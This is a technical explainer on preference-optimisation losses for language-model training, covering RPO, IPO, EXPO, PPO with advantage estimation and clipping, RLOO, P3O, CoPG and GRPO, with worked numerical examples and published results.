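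Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, later turned RPO into a framework that includes several earlier losses. Each combines a distance with a target for βh:

| Method | Distance | Target for βh |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL | Infinity |
| cDPO | KL | log[c/(1 − c)], the same for every pair |
| RPO in Nemotron-4 | KL | Δr |
| IPO | Squared | 1/2, the same for every pair |
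| Reward distillation | Squared | ηΔr |

The variant cDPO replaces the hard label with a fixed soft label c. With c = 0.9, the target for βh is 2.2 (h = 22 at β = 0.1), even if the two responses are almost equally good.

The choice of distance affects how quickly the policy reaches the target. Under the KL distance, the weight cannot exceed β in size. If a faulty score creates a reward difference of 20, the initial weight is 0.05 with the KL distance but 2 with Sun and colleagues' squared distance, which includes a factor of one half. The KL distance is less sensitive to extreme errors, but with it the policy also learns large, genuine differences more slowly. If Δr = 5 and h has reached 30 out of a target of 50, the weight is 0.004 with the KL distance and 0.2 with the squared distance.

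With the squared distance, multiplying β and η by the same factor only rescales the loss, so the optimum depends on their ratio. With the KL distance, the same change also alters the loss's shape, because η determines how close the labels are to 0 or 1. At η = 10, the soft label in the worked example rises from 0.73 to 0.99995, and the loss is nearly the same as DPO's loss with a hard label until βh approaches 10.

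Sun and colleagues also extend the KL distance to several responses. A softmax, which exponentiates values and rescales them to sum to one, turns the scores into one probability distribution over the responses and the implicit rewards into another. Each response's weight is β times the difference between its two probabilities. If a third response with a score of 0 joins A and B, the reward model's distribution is 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, while the policy's distribution starts at one third for each response. With β = 0.1 and η = 1, the first update raises the log-probability of A with a weight of 0.030 and lowers those of B and the third response with weights of 0.010 and 0.019.

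### How NVIDIA used RPO

Most of the preference data for Nemotron-4 was synthetic. Several intermediate models generated responses to each prompt, so the pairs did not come from the policy in training. Where an answer could be checked, as in mathematics, the correct response counted as preferred. For other prompts, the team first used a language model to compare the responses in both orders and kept only consistent verdicts. The team later ranked responses by the scores of NVIDIA's reward model, which had been more accurate than the language model on the hard chat pairs in RewardBench (87% against 54%).

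After supervised fine-tuning, NVIDIA trained the model with DPO on 160,000 pairs. DPO had tended to lower the probability of both responses, so the team added a small supervised loss on the preferred ones. It then ran three rounds of RPO with 300,000 pairs and less strict quality filtering. It fixed η at 1, tried values of β from 0.001 to 1, and kept the supervised loss but weakened it. Each round used the previous round's policy as its starting point and reference. As in REBEL, the targets add up across rounds, so three rounds with the same scores would triple h if each round were solved exactly.

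These are the results after each stage. MT-Bench tests conversation, GSM8K school mathematics, HumanEval coding and IFEval precise instructions.

| Benchmark | Supervised | DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval, strict by prompt | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

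The first RPO round brought the largest gain, 16.5 points on IFEval. Later rounds helped less consistently, and scores fell on HumanEval in the second and on MT-Bench in the third. These results show that RPO can work in a very large training run. They don't show that it works better than DPO, because the RPO stage had nearly twice as many pairs, started from a model that DPO had already trained, and was not compared with further DPO training on the same data. Sun and colleagues' later ablations compare the losses under more equal conditions.

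### IPO's fixed target

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) also gives h a finite target, but it doesn't use the size of the reward difference. Its loss is

(h − 1/(2τ))²

where τ is the strength of IPO's penalty. Raheja and Pochhi explain that the method addresses DPO's tendency to overfit when one response always wins. With τ = 0.1, the target is h = 5 for every labelled pair. Conventions differ, and the target of 1/β from the distillation loss with rewards of 1 and 0 is the same if τ = β/2.

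When each pair has one label, IPO puts the same limit on how far the policy can separate the two responses in every pair, while soft labels make that limit vary from pair to pair.

With a finite target, the policy can also keep the reference's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can reach zero loss while the policy still gives the preferred response a lower probability than the rejected one. If A is preferred but the reference makes B 1,000 times as probable, a target of h = 5 leaves B nearly seven times as probable. The same can happen with RPO, because both methods set how far the odds move from the reference, not the final odds.

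### Losses without an implicit reward

Hu and colleagues propose explicit preference optimisation (EXPO), which drops the implicit reward without reintroducing a separate reward model. The method is "explicit" because its loss directly specifies what the policy should match.

Hu and colleagues define the ideal policy as one that produces responses in proportion to how often people prefer them. If 73% of people prefer A to B, A should be 2.7 times as probable as B. Even if the reference already has these odds, DPO and IPO can still lower their losses by moving h away from zero, so they change a policy that needed no correction. Hu and colleagues prove that no loss in a broad family that includes both methods can both improve a policy on prompts where the reference is poor and fully preserve it on prompts where the reference is ideal.

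A soft label from a reward model would not remove this objection, because the objection is to the objective. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by about 22,000, so odds of 2.7 become about 60,000. Whether that is a fault depends on why people disagree. If A is correct and B is wrong, there is little reason to keep producing B to match the 27% who chose it. Keeping both may be better if the choice is a matter of taste.

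One version of EXPO minimises

log[1 + π(y2|x)/π(y1|x)] − λ log π(y|x)

where y1 is the preferred response, y is a sample from the reference, and λ sets how strongly the policy should stay near the reference. The first term is the DPO loss with β = 1 and the reference probabilities removed. As λ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the proportions in people's preferences, whereas DPO and IPO put all the probability on the best response as their penalties vanish.

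Hu and colleagues tested this with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a very small penalty, EXPO recovered these proportions, while DPO and IPO concentrated probability on one response. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and film reviews, and both versions of EXPO had higher win rates than DPO and IPO.

The ideal is harder to justify for long text. If A has 20 more tokens than B and every token has a probability of 0.5, A starts out about a million times less probable. EXPO's first term treats that gap as a strong preference for B, even if it comes only from length. DPO starts from h = 0 for any pair because it divides each probability by the reference model's.

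## RLHF with proximal policy optimisation

The squared and logistic losses compare two responses to the same prompt. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) needs only one response per prompt, because it trains a second network, called the value network or critic, to predict the policy's expected score. PPO raises the probability of a response that scores above this prediction and lowers the probability of one that scores below it. The critic makes a separate prediction at every token, so different parts of a response can receive different updates.

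### A reward for every token

PPO treats each token as an action. Let s_i be the prompt plus the first i − 1 tokens of the response, and t_i the token that comes next. The reward for that token is

r_i = −β log[π(t_i|s_i)/π_ref(t_i|s_i)]

The last token also receives the reward model's score, r(x, y), so the rewards over the whole response sum to this score minus the total KL penalty.

In reinforcement learning, a discount factor γ usually makes distant rewards count for less. Ziegler and colleagues set γ to 1, which removes the discount, and Lambert reports that virtually all RLHF implementations do the same. The reward model scores the complete response, so there is no good reason to give the early tokens less credit.

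A response that hits the length limit is cut off, and the reward model may score it unpredictably. Lambert suggests scoring only responses that end on their own and penalising the rest. For summaries of Reddit posts, Gao and colleagues replaced the score with −1 if a summary ran past 53 tokens.

### Estimating the advantage

The value network is usually a copy of a language model that outputs one number at each position. That number, V(s_i), predicts the sum of the rewards still to come, including the KL penalties. Training reduces the squared error between these predictions and targets computed from the sampled responses.

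The change in the prediction when the policy adds a token, plus that token's own reward, is

δ_i = r_i + γV(s_(i+1)) − V(s_i)

A positive δ_i means that things went better than expected at token i. After the last token, nothing remains to predict and V is zero. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) then adds up the later values of δ with shrinking weights:

A_i = δ_i + γλδ_(i+1) + (γλ)²δ_(i+2) + …

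The setting λ lies between 0 and 1 and is commonly 0.95. At λ = 0, the advantage depends only on the next prediction, so it has little noise but is affected by any error in the value network. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the total reward from token i onwards minus V(s_i). Errors in later predictions no longer matter, but all the randomness in the rest of the response adds noise.

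Suppose response B from the worked example has only three tokens, which stand for a sensible opening, a digression and an ending. Its score is 0.5. The policy still equals the reference, so the KL penalties are zero.

| Token | Value before the token | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.275 | −0.3 |
| Digression | 1.1 | −0.7 | −0.605 | −0.6 |
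| Ending | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With λ = 0, the update reinforces the opening and discourages the digression. With λ = 0.95, it also discourages the opening, because the digression followed it. Lower values of λ therefore assign credit to individual tokens more precisely, but they depend more on an accurate value network.

### The clipped objective

PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. From the second step on, the policy π differs from π_old, the policy that generated the batch. (π_old changes with every batch, whereas π_ref stays frozen throughout.) The probability ratio

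ρ_i = π(t_i|s_i)/π_old(t_i|s_i)

measures how much more or less likely token t_i has become. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

min[ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i]

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit. Gao and colleagues used ε = 0.2 for their PPO baseline, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2. The advantages A_i stay fixed during these steps.

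At the first step every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the advantage times ∇log π(t_i|s_i), as in an ordinary policy gradient. Later, the ratio corrects for the older samples: a token that the policy now produces 1.1 times as often counts 1.1 times as much. The minimum decides when a token's gradient drops to zero:

| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
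| Positive advantage | Raises the probability | Raises the probability | No update |
| Negative advantage | No update | Lowers the probability | Lowers the probability |

A token stops contributing to the gradient only when its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction. If updates to other tokens have pushed its probability the wrong way, the token still contributes a gradient that can correct this.

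The limits are relative, so they matter most for rare tokens. A token with probability 0.40 and a positive advantage can rise to 0.48 before its gradient vanishes, while one with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. If its probability rose to the limit in every batch, the rare token would need 35 batches to reach a probability of 0.5. For this reason, DAPO, a method for training reasoning models, sets the upper limit separately to allow larger increases.

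Gao and colleagues object that clipping doesn't keep the new policy close to the old one. The probabilities of all tokens depend on the same parameters, so a token's probability can keep changing because of updates from other tokens, even when its own gradient is zero. Ratios within the limits can also compound. If each token in a 200-token response becomes 1.2 times as likely, the whole response becomes about 7 × 10¹⁵ times as likely. They also point out that clipped tokens contribute nothing to the update, which wastes part of the batch.

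The effect of clipping depends on how often PPO reuses a batch. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch, or roughly 15,600 updates from two million responses for summarisation. DAPO takes 16 gradient steps per batch. The Tülu 3 team took four for its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one at 405 billion, to keep training stable. Lambert notes that PPO runs on language models often use a single step per batch, so the probability ratio between the new and old policies stays at 1 and clipping never happens. PPO then reduces to a policy gradient with a learned baseline, and differs from a pairwise policy gradient mainly in its value network.

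Pairwise losses such as DPO can reuse a batch without clipping or a ratio to π_old. REBEL instead relies on the finite target in its squared loss. Noukhovitch and colleagues' results with old samples also favour the pairwise loss, although they did not test the effect of the ratio.

### The worked example with whole responses

If the whole response counts as one action, PPO's advantage is the response's score minus V(x), the value estimate for the prompt. Suppose response A scores 1.5 and response B, a vague answer, scores 0.5. If V(x) is 0.8, their advantages are 0.7 and −0.3, so PPO raises the probability of A and lowers that of B. If V(x) is badly fitted and equals 0, the advantages are 1.5 and 0.5, so PPO reinforces the vague answer if it samples B for this prompt.

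An error in the estimate of the expected score averages out over many samples, as a shift in the reward does. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses and the policy gives A 30% of the time. The expected score is then 0.8, so the first estimate is right. Let the policy's only parameter be the log-odds of A over B. The true gradient of the expected reward is 0.21, and PPO's average update equals this with either estimate, but a poor estimate makes individual updates much noisier.

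The value network estimates V(x), the expected score of the policy's response to prompt x. The score of a second, independently sampled response is an unbiased estimate of the same quantity, so it can replace the network's estimate. Wu and colleagues do this in P3O, their pairwise policy-gradient method. Each response's score serves as the other's baseline, so both responses contribute to the update.

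These are the results in the two-response example, with two sampled responses in every case:

| Baseline | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value estimate, 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Score of the other response | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Poor value estimate, 0 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

The pair is noisier than a perfect value network because a single score is a rough estimate of an average, so it needs about 3.6 times as many responses to reach the same precision. But with a value estimate of 0, PPO needs 2.5 times as many responses as the pair. On the low side, the two methods break even at an estimate of about 0.44, so PPO keeps its advantage here if the network underestimates the value by less than about 0.36.

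Generating a second response also doubles the number of responses generated for each prompt or, if the total number of responses stays the same, halves the number of different prompts in a batch. In this example, 58% of the pairs would contain the same response twice and produce no update. Real policies rarely generate exactly the same response twice, but a pair with nearly equal scores produces almost no update in a policy gradient.

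The value network avoids this drawback by learning from many prompts, but it has to predict the general level of the scores for each prompt, including any arbitrary shift in the reward model. With a pair of responses to the same prompt, subtracting one score from the other cancels that shift.

### Credit for single tokens

A pairwise loss multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by a single number, so every token in a response gets the same weight. In the worked example, it therefore lowers the probability of every token in B, including the sensible opening, unless A opens with the same words. PPO can in principle make the digression less likely without also making the opening less likely.

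Whether it does so in practice depends on the value network. The reward model scores only complete responses, so the data contain no label marking B's second token as the mistake. The network has to infer this from other responses in which similar digressions led to low scores. Wu and colleagues consider this token-level credit assignment an unnecessary complication for rewards learned from comparisons, since the labellers compared complete responses.

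Methods without a value network can also assign credit to individual tokens, but they have to generate more text. REFUEL branches conversations to isolate one reply at a time, while PPO estimates an advantage for every token from a single response.

### Memory and running time

The value network adds more to memory than a frozen network of the same size. Training with the widely used optimiser Adam requires storing four numbers per parameter: the parameter itself, its gradient and two running averages. A frozen parameter requires only one. With four networks of equal size, PPO trains two and freezes two, so it stores 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10 numbers per parameter. A pairwise method with a reward model stores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. DPO stores only four if it computes the reference model's log-probabilities in advance. These counts exclude the intermediate results that a network stores during a forward pass,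 which can also be large.

Gao and colleagues measured the running time and peak memory of PPO and REBEL on A6000 GPUs. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries, with 512 prompts per batch, and averaged the results over 100 batches. The times include both generation and updates. PPO was slower and needed more memory, even though REBEL generated two responses to each prompt. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the second network that PPO has to update.

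Online DPO (also called iterative DPO) used about as much time and memory as REBEL, as did REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) with two responses per prompt. RLOO is a policy gradient method that uses the average score of the other responses as the baseline. With four responses, it used more of both than REBEL. Ordinary DPO and REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, used the least time and memory, but their summaries won fewer comparisons.

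Two features of the set-up limit how far the result generalises. At this size, Gao and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a mostly frozen network. Most parameters therefore needed no gradients or running averages, so the count of 10 against 6 does not apply. The summaries were also at most 53 tokens long, which makes a second response quick to generate. Lambert describes reasoning models that write 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer, and generation is a much bigger bottleneck at that length. REBEL's advantage per batch of prompts could then shrink or disappear. Its advantage per scored response would shrink less, because each REBEL batch contained twice as many responses as a PPO batch.

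### Sensitivity to implementation

PPO has more parts that can go wrong. Wu and colleagues list the value network's starting point, the normalisation of advantages and the treatment of rewards among the causes of instability. Tülu 3 and InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, used value networks that started from the reward model, which can already score text. Others start the value network from the fine-tuned language model with a randomly initialised output layer. The value network's first predictions are then close to meaningless, like the estimate of 0 in the example.

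Implementations also differ in how they average the loss over tokens. If an implementation first averages within each response, a token in a four-token response has a weight of 1/4 and a token in a seven-token response has a weight of 1/7. Each token in a long bad response is then penalised less than each token in a short one. Averaging over all tokens in the batch removes this difference, but gives long responses more influence overall. Lambert finds no single best option and notes that RLHF practitioners often choose whichever is most numerically stable.

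Large systems usually generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. If π_old comes from the generating program, the probability ratio can therefore differ from 1 before the first update, when it should be exactly 1. Many systems recompute the old probabilities in the training program, then add a separate correction for the mismatch. They cap this correction (at 2 in one open codebase) so that a few tokens cannot dominate the update. DPO and REBEL need only log-probabilities from the training program, so the mismatch affects which responses are used for training but does not enter the loss as a ratio.

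Gao and colleagues argue that much of this complexity is left over from PPO's original use, training small networks from scratch to control simulated machines. Random starting parameters and unpredictable surroundings made those updates very noisy. A pretrained language model starts from a much better policy, and adding a token changes the text in a fully predictable way. Lambert likewise considers PPO's limits on step size far less important for fine-tuning, since the KL penalty already restrains the policy.

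A method without a value network or clipping can still need tuning, though. In their experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gao and colleagues lowered REBEL's η from 1,000,000 in the first round to 10,000 in the second and 100 in the third. A user with a different reward model would presumably have to find new values.

### Long responses and rare rewards

A value network should help most on tasks with long responses and rare successes. Suppose a policy solves a mathematics problem once in 100 attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Only about 2% of pairs then contain one success and one failure. In nearly all the others, both attempts fail and the pairwise policy gradient is zero. A good value network could still assign a high value to a promising first step in a failed attempt, so that training reinforces that step. To do this, it would first have to learn from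 successes on other problems.

The choice of λ is critical for long responses. At λ = 0.95, the weight of the final score shrinks to about 5 × 10⁻²³ over 1,000 tokens. The score then has almost no direct effect on the updates for early tokens, which depend on the value network to pass the information back. At λ = 0.999, the score keeps 37% of its weight over 1,000 tokens, but the updates are also noisier.

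According to Lambert, Value-based augmented PPO (VAPO) pre-trains the value network, as the earlier Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) did, and adapts the λ in GAE to the length of the response. Pre-training should prevent early updates from relying on meaningless value predictions, and a λ closer to 1 for long responses would let the final score influence the advantage estimates for their opening tokens. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the policy improved when the value network could read the reference answer, which also suggests that better value estimates help the policy.

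Lambert presents VAPO as evidence that value networks are promising compared with GRPO, which does not use one. But VAPO also adopts DAPO's higher upper clipping limit and its way of averaging the loss over tokens, so a better overall result would not show how much of the gain came from the value network. Lambert also notes that researchers have not yet established best practices for training a value network from a language model.

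## Policy-gradient losses on pairs and groups

When a second response supplies the baseline instead of PPO's value network, the update depends on the scores only through the reward difference Δr. The best known of several algorithms that build on this idea is GRPO, which extends it from pairs to larger groups.

### From REINFORCE to a pair

REINFORCE samples a response y and follows r(x, y)∇log π(y|x), where r(x, y) is the response's score. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on y from the score leaves the average update unchanged, because ∇log π(y|x) averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The baseline can be the score of a second response drawn independently.

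If each response's score is the other's baseline, y1 contributes Δr∇log π(y1|x) and y2 contributes −Δr∇log π(y2|x). The average of the two is

½Δr × ∇[log π(y1|x) − log π(y2|x)]

The gradient weight is therefore ½Δr, or 0.5 in the worked example.

This is RLOO with two samples. With k responses, the baseline is the mean of the other k − 1 scores, so each advantage is k/(k − 1) times the difference between the response's score and the mean of all k scores. If an implementation subtracts the mean of all k scores instead, the average update has the same direction but is smaller, by half for a pair and by one-sixteenth for 16 responses.

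Larger groups give a less noisy baseline. If scores are independent with variance 1, an advantage has variance 2 with a pair and 1.07 with a group of 16. But the same total number of responses covers eight times as many prompts in pairs as in groups of 16.

### Several steps on one batch

At the first step on a fresh batch, the gradient of REBEL's squared loss has the same direction as RLOO's. REBEL gives each pair a weight of 2Δr/η, which is 4/η times RLOO's weight. Since this factor is the same for every pair, adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it.

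The squared loss and the policy gradient differ from the second step on. The squared loss's weight shrinks as h_t, measured against the policy that generated the batch, approaches its target of ηΔr. A policy gradient has no target and instead estimates the gradient of the expected reward at the current policy. This estimate is correct only for responses sampled from that policy, so the samples need a correction if training reuses the batch.

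P3O, the pairwise algorithm of Wu and colleagues, makes this correction with importance weights. Let ρ1 and ρ2 be PPO's ratio π/π_old, taken over each complete response. The gradient weight becomes

½Δr × ρ1 × ρ2

The first ratio corrects for how often π_old produced y1. The second is needed because y2 supplies the baseline, which should average to the expected score under the current policy.

Suppose that A and B are the only possible responses, π_old gives each half the time, and η = 1. In this table, the squared loss's weights are divided by 4 so that all three columns start at the same value:

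| h_t | Squared loss | RLOO without correction | P3O before clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

P3O's weight falls because the current policy would rarely generate B, so a pair containing both responses would be less common in a fresh batch. The weight never changes sign, so without clipping or a KL penalty, P3O would keep moving towards a policy that always gives A, while the squared loss would stop at h_t = 1.

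The ratios can become extreme for long responses. If every token in a 200-token response becomes 1% more likely, the response becomes 7.3 times as likely. If this happens to both responses, the product of their ratios is about 54. If one response's tokens become 1% more likely and the other's 1% less likely, the product is 0.98. The weights are therefore most volatile when both probabilities move in the same direction.

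Wu and colleagues limit the updates with either of two forms of clipping. One, separate clipping, applies PPO's per-token clipping to each whole response. With ε = 0.2, the better response stops contributing to the gradient once its probability ratio exceeds 1.2, and the worse one stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. If both reach these limits, the odds of the better response over the worse have risen by a factor of 1.5.

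Joint clipping instead limits the change in log π(y1|x) − log π(y2|x) since the policy generated the batch. The gradient becomes zero for both responses once the ratio of their probabilities has changed by a factor of exp(0.2), or about 1.22, in the intended direction. But this does not limit how far the two probabilities can rise or fall together. If both responses become 1.5 times as likely, the difference is unchanged, so the update continues to push their probabilities apart. In that case, separate clipping would stop raising the better response's probability but continue to lower the worse one's.

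Both forms of clipping apply to complete responses, which makes them much stricter than PPO's clipping of single tokens. A 200-token response reaches a ratio of 1.2 when its tokens become only 0.09% more likely on average. In Wu and colleagues' ablation on dialogue data, joint clipping improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence, especially early in training, but slightly lowered the final reward. Clipping helped more at higher learning rates.

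P3O includes the KL penalty in the reward, which changes Δr to Δr − βh. The term h is computed from the policy that generated the batch and stays fixed during the updates on that batch.

### Data from other models

Importance weights require the probability the original model gave each response. If people wrote the responses, no such probability exists. *Contrastive Policy Gradient* (Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) shows how to apply the pairwise gradient to such data without importance weights.

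Their method, CoPG, maximises

h(Δr − βh/2)

and its gradient weight is Δr − βh. Completing the square turns the expression into

[Δr² − (Δr − βh)²]/(2β)

Δr does not depend on the policy, so maximising this objective is the same as minimising the squared loss. Although CoPG is derived from policy gradients, it is therefore equivalent to Fisch and colleagues' distillation loss when the pairs and the reference are fixed.

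If both responses come from the current policy, CoPG's gradient matches that of two-sample RLOO with the KL penalty in the reward, up to a constant factor. If the responses come from another source, such as old data, CoPG's gradient still leads to the optimal policy π*. The proof requires the sampling distributions and the reference policy to assign nonzero probability to the same responses.

Only one baseline gives this guarantee. The gradient ∇log π(y|x) does not generally average to zero over another model's samples, so changing the baseline changes the policy that training produces. With pairs, the correct baseline for each response is the expected reward, minus the KL penalty, of responses from the distribution that supplied the other response. The other response's reward, minus its KL penalty, is an estimate of this expected value.

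Flet-Berliac and colleagues illustrate the problem with three options that have rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1. The worst option makes up 80% of the data on average. Without a baseline, the first update pushes every option up in proportion to its reward times its frequency, so the worst option receives 65% of the total push. In their experiment, this made the policy worse than at the start. Subtracting the current policy's exact expected reward helped but still led to the wrong final policy, while CoPG reached the optimum.

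Flet-Berliac and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B to summarise Reddit posts on a fixed set of pairs. For DPO and IPO, they used the reward model that supplied CoPG's scores to relabel which response in each pair was preferred. With the best β for each method, CoPG reached a higher reward than DPO or IPO, and reached it sooner. They suggest that DPO did worse because it used only a win-or-lose label for each pair. On a dialogue dataset, CoPG also achieved higher rewards at a lower KL divergence.

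The evaluation used the training reward model as the ground truth, so it measured how well each method maximised that model's scores and is only weak evidence of the quality of the summaries. When β was too small, the reward collapsed without any sign of overfitting in the validation loss, so a fixed dataset was not enough to detect the failure.

CoPG also works with scores that do not come from a preference model. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to train on the discrete ratings of a language-model judge, and cites lower memory use and simpler tuning than PPO as further reasons for choosing it.

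### GRPO

GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each one the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Every token in a response gets the same advantage, which is used in PPO's clipped objective. The loss can also include a KL penalty, but the definition in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) allows a coefficient of zero.

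With two responses, the mean lies halfway between the scores and the standard deviation is half the distance between them. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1 for any nonzero Δr, and the gradient weight is ½ whether the rewards differ by 0.1 or by 5. (Software that divides by k − 1 when computing the variance gives advantages of +0.71 and −0.71.) If the scores are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. Implementations usually avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, which makes both advantages zero.

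Normalisation makes GRPO insensitive to the scale of the reward model's scores, and to any shift that depends only on the prompt. But with pairs, normalisation also discards the size of the difference between the two scores, so GRPO is as vulnerable to wrongly ranked near-ties as training on hard labels is. With RLOO, the update would be proportional to that difference, so most wrong rankings would have little effect.

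In groups of more than two responses, the advantages retain some information about the size of the score differences, because each difference is divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. But when every response in a group is about equally good, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it can turn small errors in the scores into advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

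If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, normalising a pair makes no difference. The only pairs with a signal have Δr = 1 or −1, so RLOO's weight is also ½ in size. In a larger group of K responses, m of them correct, GRPO's update (before any clipping) is

√(m(K − m))/K × (average gradient of the correct responses − average gradient of the wrong ones)

where "gradient" means ∇log π(y|x). Subtracting the mean without normalising would give a factor of m(K − m)/K² instead. For 16 responses, the factors are:

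| Correct responses | GRPO | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Normalisation therefore gives relatively more weight to problems that the policy almost always fails, and by symmetry to those it almost always solves.

### Is GRPO a form of DPO?

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *It Takes Two* that GRPO works because the contrast between better and worse responses reduces the variance of the gradient. The usual explanation is that a large group gives an accurate estimate of the average score. DPO relies on a similar contrast between responses. On Wu and Ma's account, group size affects only how precisely GRPO estimates the contrast, so two responses should be enough.

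In the paper's experiments, GRPO with two responses per prompt retained 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with 16, using 12.5% as many responses and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% figure comes from the January 2026 revision. The first version described the performance as "on par".

The result depends on how often a pair contains one correct and one wrong answer. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 0.5 but only 9.5% at p = 0.05. At p = 0.05, a group of 16 has a 56% chance of containing a correct answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly recommends pairs for pass rates between 30% and 70% and larger groups for hard problems. Larger groups have less of an advantage when the total number of responses is fixed. At p = 0.05, 16 responses spread over eight prompts give 0.76 useful pairs on average,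 while 16 responses to one prompt give 0.56 useful groups.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that with binary rewards, no clipping and whole responses as actions, GRPO's gradient has the same form as DPO's. Both are weighted averages of differences between ∇log π for a correct response and ∇log π for a wrong one. The weights are all positive, so both methods push up the probability of correct responses relative to wrong ones, but by different amounts.

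Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, proves that GRPO is not equivalent to DPO. He calls two objectives equivalent if they lead to the same preference ordering and optimal decisions, and he tests this by reducing each objective to a standard form. In that form, an objective's comparison of two responses can depend on the prompt and those two responses, but not on other responses sampled from the policy.

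His counterexample has four responses, a, b, c and d, with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only a and b, their advantages are +1 and −1, a difference of 2. If it contains all four, the mean is 0.425 and the standard deviation about 0.44. The advantages of a and b are then 1.31 and 0.40, a difference of 0.91. (Gaikwad gives 0.89 because he rounds the standard deviation to 0.45.)

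The argument doesn't depend on the two groups differing in size. Changing d's reward from −0.2 to −2.2 in the group of four lowers the difference between a and b from 0.91 to 0.32, so one very bad response can weaken the contrast between two good ones by almost two-thirds. DPO's loss for a and b would be the same in every case.

Response b also goes from a negative advantage in the pair to a positive one in the group of four. This comes from subtracting the mean, so it happens in RLOO as well. In GRPO, unlike in RLOO, the difference between the advantages of a and b also depends on the scores of c and d. In RLOO with four responses, that difference is always 4/3 times the difference in reward. Gaikwad lists RLOO as group-dependent too, but his example does not show this for groups of a fixed size.

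*It Takes Two* is right that GRPO and DPO update the policy in the same direction when each pair contains one correct and one wrong answer. But most losses on pairs share this direction, so it does not make the two methods the same. DPO's weight falls as the policy moves away from the reference, whereas GRPO's weights depend on the reference only through a KL penalty, if one is used. The two methods can therefore produce different final policies even when they start in the same direction.

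Gaikwad is right that the objectives differ, and the difference matters most for groups of more than two responses with graded scores. For a pair with binary rewards, his group effect disappears because there are no other responses. His notion of equivalence is also coarse, since it puts cDPO in the same class as DPO even though, with one label per pair, cDPO has a finite target for h and DPO does not. Methods that are equivalent in his sense can still need different stopping points and produce different policies.

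### Squared losses on groups

A squared loss can also use a whole group, without a separate calculation for each pair. For any K numbers, the squared differences over all pairs add up to K times the sum of the squared deviations from the mean:

sum over pairs of (v_i − v_j)² = K × sum over i of (v_i − v̄)²

For example, if a third response scores 0, the pairwise score differences among A, B and the third response are 1, 1.5 and 0.5, and their squares sum to 3.5. The mean score is 0.67, and the squared deviations from it sum to 1.17, one-third of 3.5.

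Let v_i be response i's score minus its implicit reward, β log[π(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)]. The difference between two of these values is Δr − βh for that pair, so the sum of the values' squared deviations from the group mean is proportional to the total squared loss over all pairs. With 16 responses, the program needs only 16 deviations to cover all 120 pairs. These pairs are not independent comparisons, since each response appears in 15 of them.

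When the policy equals the reference, the gradient of this group loss weights each ∇log π(y_i|x) in proportion to r_i minus the group's mean reward. RLOO with K samples has a gradient in the same direction, so the squared loss and the policy gradient agree on the first step for groups as well as pairs.

Moonshot AI trained its language models Kimi k1.5 and Kimi K2 with a close relative of this loss. With β for the strength of the penalty and π_old for the policy that generated the group, K2's loss is the average over the group of

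(r_i − r̄ − β log[π(y_i|x)/π_old(y_i|x)])²

where r̄ is the group's mean score. Kimi k1.5 starts from the single-response squared loss and uses r̄ as an estimate of β log Z(x). Its gradient is the same as K2's apart from a constant factor, so the two models differ mainly in how the loss is written.

K2's loss subtracts the mean of the scores but not the mean of the log-ratios. It therefore equals the average squared deviation from the identity plus

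β² × (mean log-ratio)²

The extra term penalises the policy if the group's responses become more or less probable on average. It therefore discourages the policy from making all the responses less probable together, which a loss on pairs allows.

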